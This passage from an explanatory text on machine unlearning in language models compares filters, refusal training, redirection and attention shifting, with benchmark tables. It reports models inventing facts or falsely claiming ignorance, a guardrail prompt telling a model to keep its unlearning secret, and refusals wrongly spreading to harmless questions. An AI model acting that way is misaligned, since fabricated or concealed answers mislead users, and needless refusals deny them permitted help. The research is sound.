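Some filters also have to store the data they hide. One design in Ren and colleagues' survey stores the forget data in a searchable database. When a prompt matches an entry, the system retrieves the entry and adds an instruction to keep it confidential. A company that used this to answer an erasure request would hold an extra copy of the data it was supposed to erase. A list of blocked names creates the same problem to a lesser degree. Pan and Wang's ICCU stores less because it discards the forget questions.

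### The price of refusing, filtering and redirecting

Refusals can spread to harmless questions. Refusal tuning nearly halved one Llama model's score on direct questions about people it was meant to remember, as Ye and colleagues found. Even a low error rate can cause many wrong refusals, because forbidden questions are rare in ordinary use. ICCU, running on Llama-3-8B, refused 96.8 per cent of WMDP's biology questions and 3.1 per cent of general exam questions. Suppose that a service has the same error rates and that one question in a thousand is forbidden. Out of 100,000 questions, the system would correctly refuse about 97 and wrongly refuse about 3,100, so some 97 per cent of its refusals would be mistakes. (The exam includes specialist biology, so everyday questions might trigger fewer.)

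Unlike deletion, a filter requires the system to check every question or reply for as long as the service exists, and each new removal request adds something to look for. Ren and colleagues describe a version with four language-model agents. One drafts a reply, another writes several redacted versions, a third scores them and the last composes the final text. The method needs no training, but each reply takes several model calls.

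The alternative can be worse when requests keep coming. If each round of weight changes costs a model 3 per cent of its remaining ability, the share left after n rounds is

0.97^n

After 20 rounds that is about 54 per cent, a loss of roughly 45 per cent. Ren and colleagues use this example and say real losses per round are often larger. A filter like ICCU avoids this loss because it does not change the weights.

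Redirection creates a different problem, because it makes the system assert false things. A model that processes Stephen King as Donald Trump attributes Trump's childhood and books to King. The European regulation also gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, so a developer who met an erasure request this way might soon receive a complaint about accuracy. Redirection also misleads users, because a fluent wrong answer gives no warning that anything is missing.

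### Whether the model admits that it can't answer

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) turn this concern into a benchmark in *Unlearners Can Lie*. They say an honest unlearned model should keep its general ability and still state the knowledge it retains. It should also lose the knowledge in the forget set, acknowledge that it can't answer questions about it, and maintain that position when asked again. They count a model as dishonest if it confidently reconstructs the forgotten fact, invents a replacement, or declines at first and then answers a reworded question. By this standard, replacing Harry Potter facts with plausible alternatives is dishonest even when it works perfectly.

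They tested nine methods on WMDP's biology questions. One trains the model to say "I don't know", three, including RMU, scramble internal features, and five are forms of gradient ascent or preference optimization. None met the whole standard. RMU did best overall because it lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions and did little damage elsewhere, but the resulting model seldom answered that it didn't know. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks, the RMU model made up a description. The model trained with negative preference optimization produced repeated tokens.

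To see whether a refusal lasts, Gu and colleagues ask a follow-up question. Their main score is

refused both times = refused first time × share of those refused again

The table gives results in per cent. The agreement column shows how often the model agreed with its own answers to common-sense questions when asked to check them. BLUR here is an unlearning method, unrelated to Hu and colleagues' benchmark of the same name.

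| | Refused first time | Refused both times | Agreement with own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.85 | 1.53 | 87.88 |
| RMU | 1.36 | 0.19 | 89.63 |
| BLUR | 8.76 | 6.64 | 89.02 |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.41 | 26.17 | 83.00 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86 | 45.42 | 91.00 |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.31 | 63.00 | 95.40 |

RMU makes the model much worse at answering these questions, but it declines to answer them slightly less often than before. Training the model afterwards to say "I don't know" makes it refuse often, but only about 41 per cent of those refusals persist after the follow-up.

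Gu and colleagues' remedy, ReVa, takes 20 prompts that the unlearned model already refuses, extracts the activation direction associated with refusing, and trains the model to shift its activations on forget-set text in that direction. LUNAR uses a similar technique. About 75 per cent of the refusals last when ReVa is applied after RMU, and 98 per cent when it is applied after BLUR. But on multiple-choice questions with an "I don't know" option, the ReVa models choose that option less than 10 per cent of the time.

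The "I don't know" option can mislead an evaluator in the other direction. Models unlearned with gradient ascent methods chose it very often when it was always option E, but they chose E at similar rates when Gu and colleagues replaced its text with "I like the weather in California". When the option was placed at random among the five, models unlearned with negative preference optimization picked "I don't know" 19 per cent of the time and the California sentence 18 per cent, both close to chance. Without a control like this one, the strong preference for "I don't know" that Reisizadeh and colleagues saw after the same method is weak evidence that a model recognizes its own ignorance.

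"I don't know" is honest only if the model doesn't know the answer, which Gu and colleagues judge in their benchmark by multiple-choice accuracy. This catches the method that trains refusals directly, because its model still picks many right answers. But low accuracy may not mean the facts are gone, since Deeb and Roger recovered most of the lost accuracy from an RMU model by retraining it. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study such relearning attacks in depth. If the facts are still in the weights, ReVa may have made the model more consistent in falsely saying "I don't know". A system that withholds information could instead tell users that it can't discuss the subject, but the Harry Potter prompt in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* told the model to keep its unlearning secret.

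### Attention shifting

Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, try to avoid false answers without training on stock refusals. They work on attention, the part of a language model that decides how much each token in the text influences the processing of another. For any one token, these influences are weights that add up to one. Tan and colleagues first find the tokens that carry a fact, by hiding each token in turn and measuring how the model's uncertainty changes. They then set a target with less attention on those tokens. With a_j for the original attention to token j, m_j equal to 1 for a fact-bearing token and 0 for any other, and λ for the strength of suppression,

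new a_j = a_j × (1 − λm_j) / Σ a_k × (1 − λm_k)

where the sum runs over all tokens k. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "hairdresser" receives 0.6 of the attention and everything else 0.4. With λ at 0.9, the target for "hairdresser" is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.4), or about 0.13, and the remaining tokens share 0.87. An adapter with about 12 million weights learns to produce this pattern on the forget set. On retain examples, it learns to pay slightly *more* attention to the important tokens.

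Tan and colleagues tested this on a Llama-2-7B model that had to forget five of TOFU's invented authors. The table compares the method with four others, all of which also use retain examples. Overlap is ROUGE-L on the forget questions. Before unlearning, accuracy was 0.70 on the other invented authors and 0.83 on general knowledge.

| | Overlap with forgotten answers | Forget quality | Accuracy, other authors | Accuracy, general knowledge |
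|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Inverted hinge loss | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| ULD | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Attention shifting | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Attention shifting preserves the most knowledge. In the abstract of their NeurIPS 2025 paper, Tan and colleagues claim up to 15 per cent higher accuracy than earlier methods on TOFU and 10 per cent on a second benchmark. Attention shifting leads inverted hinge loss by only two or three points, but replies from models trained with inverted hinge loss still contain far more of the answers that were meant to be forgotten.

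According to GPT-4's grading, the model's answers never contained a forgotten fact or an invented one. When Tan and colleagues reworded the questions or added noise to them, 5 to 7 per cent of the answers contained an invented fact.

Tan and colleagues' method scores low on forget quality because it doesn't imitate a retrained model, which would guess. They prefer a refusal, a minimal reply or even silence where a false answer could do harm. They also acknowledge that the method suppresses behaviour without fully erasing knowledge, so probing might reveal traces of the knowledge, and further training on the forgotten data can restore it.

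Their sample replies show that a judge's verdict can depend on what counts as false. Asked where the invented author Evelyn Desmet was born, the original model answers Brussels and the ULD model answers London. The model with shifted attention replies, "Nobody knows." That reply is untrue, because the training data includes her birthplace, but it doesn't give a wrong one.
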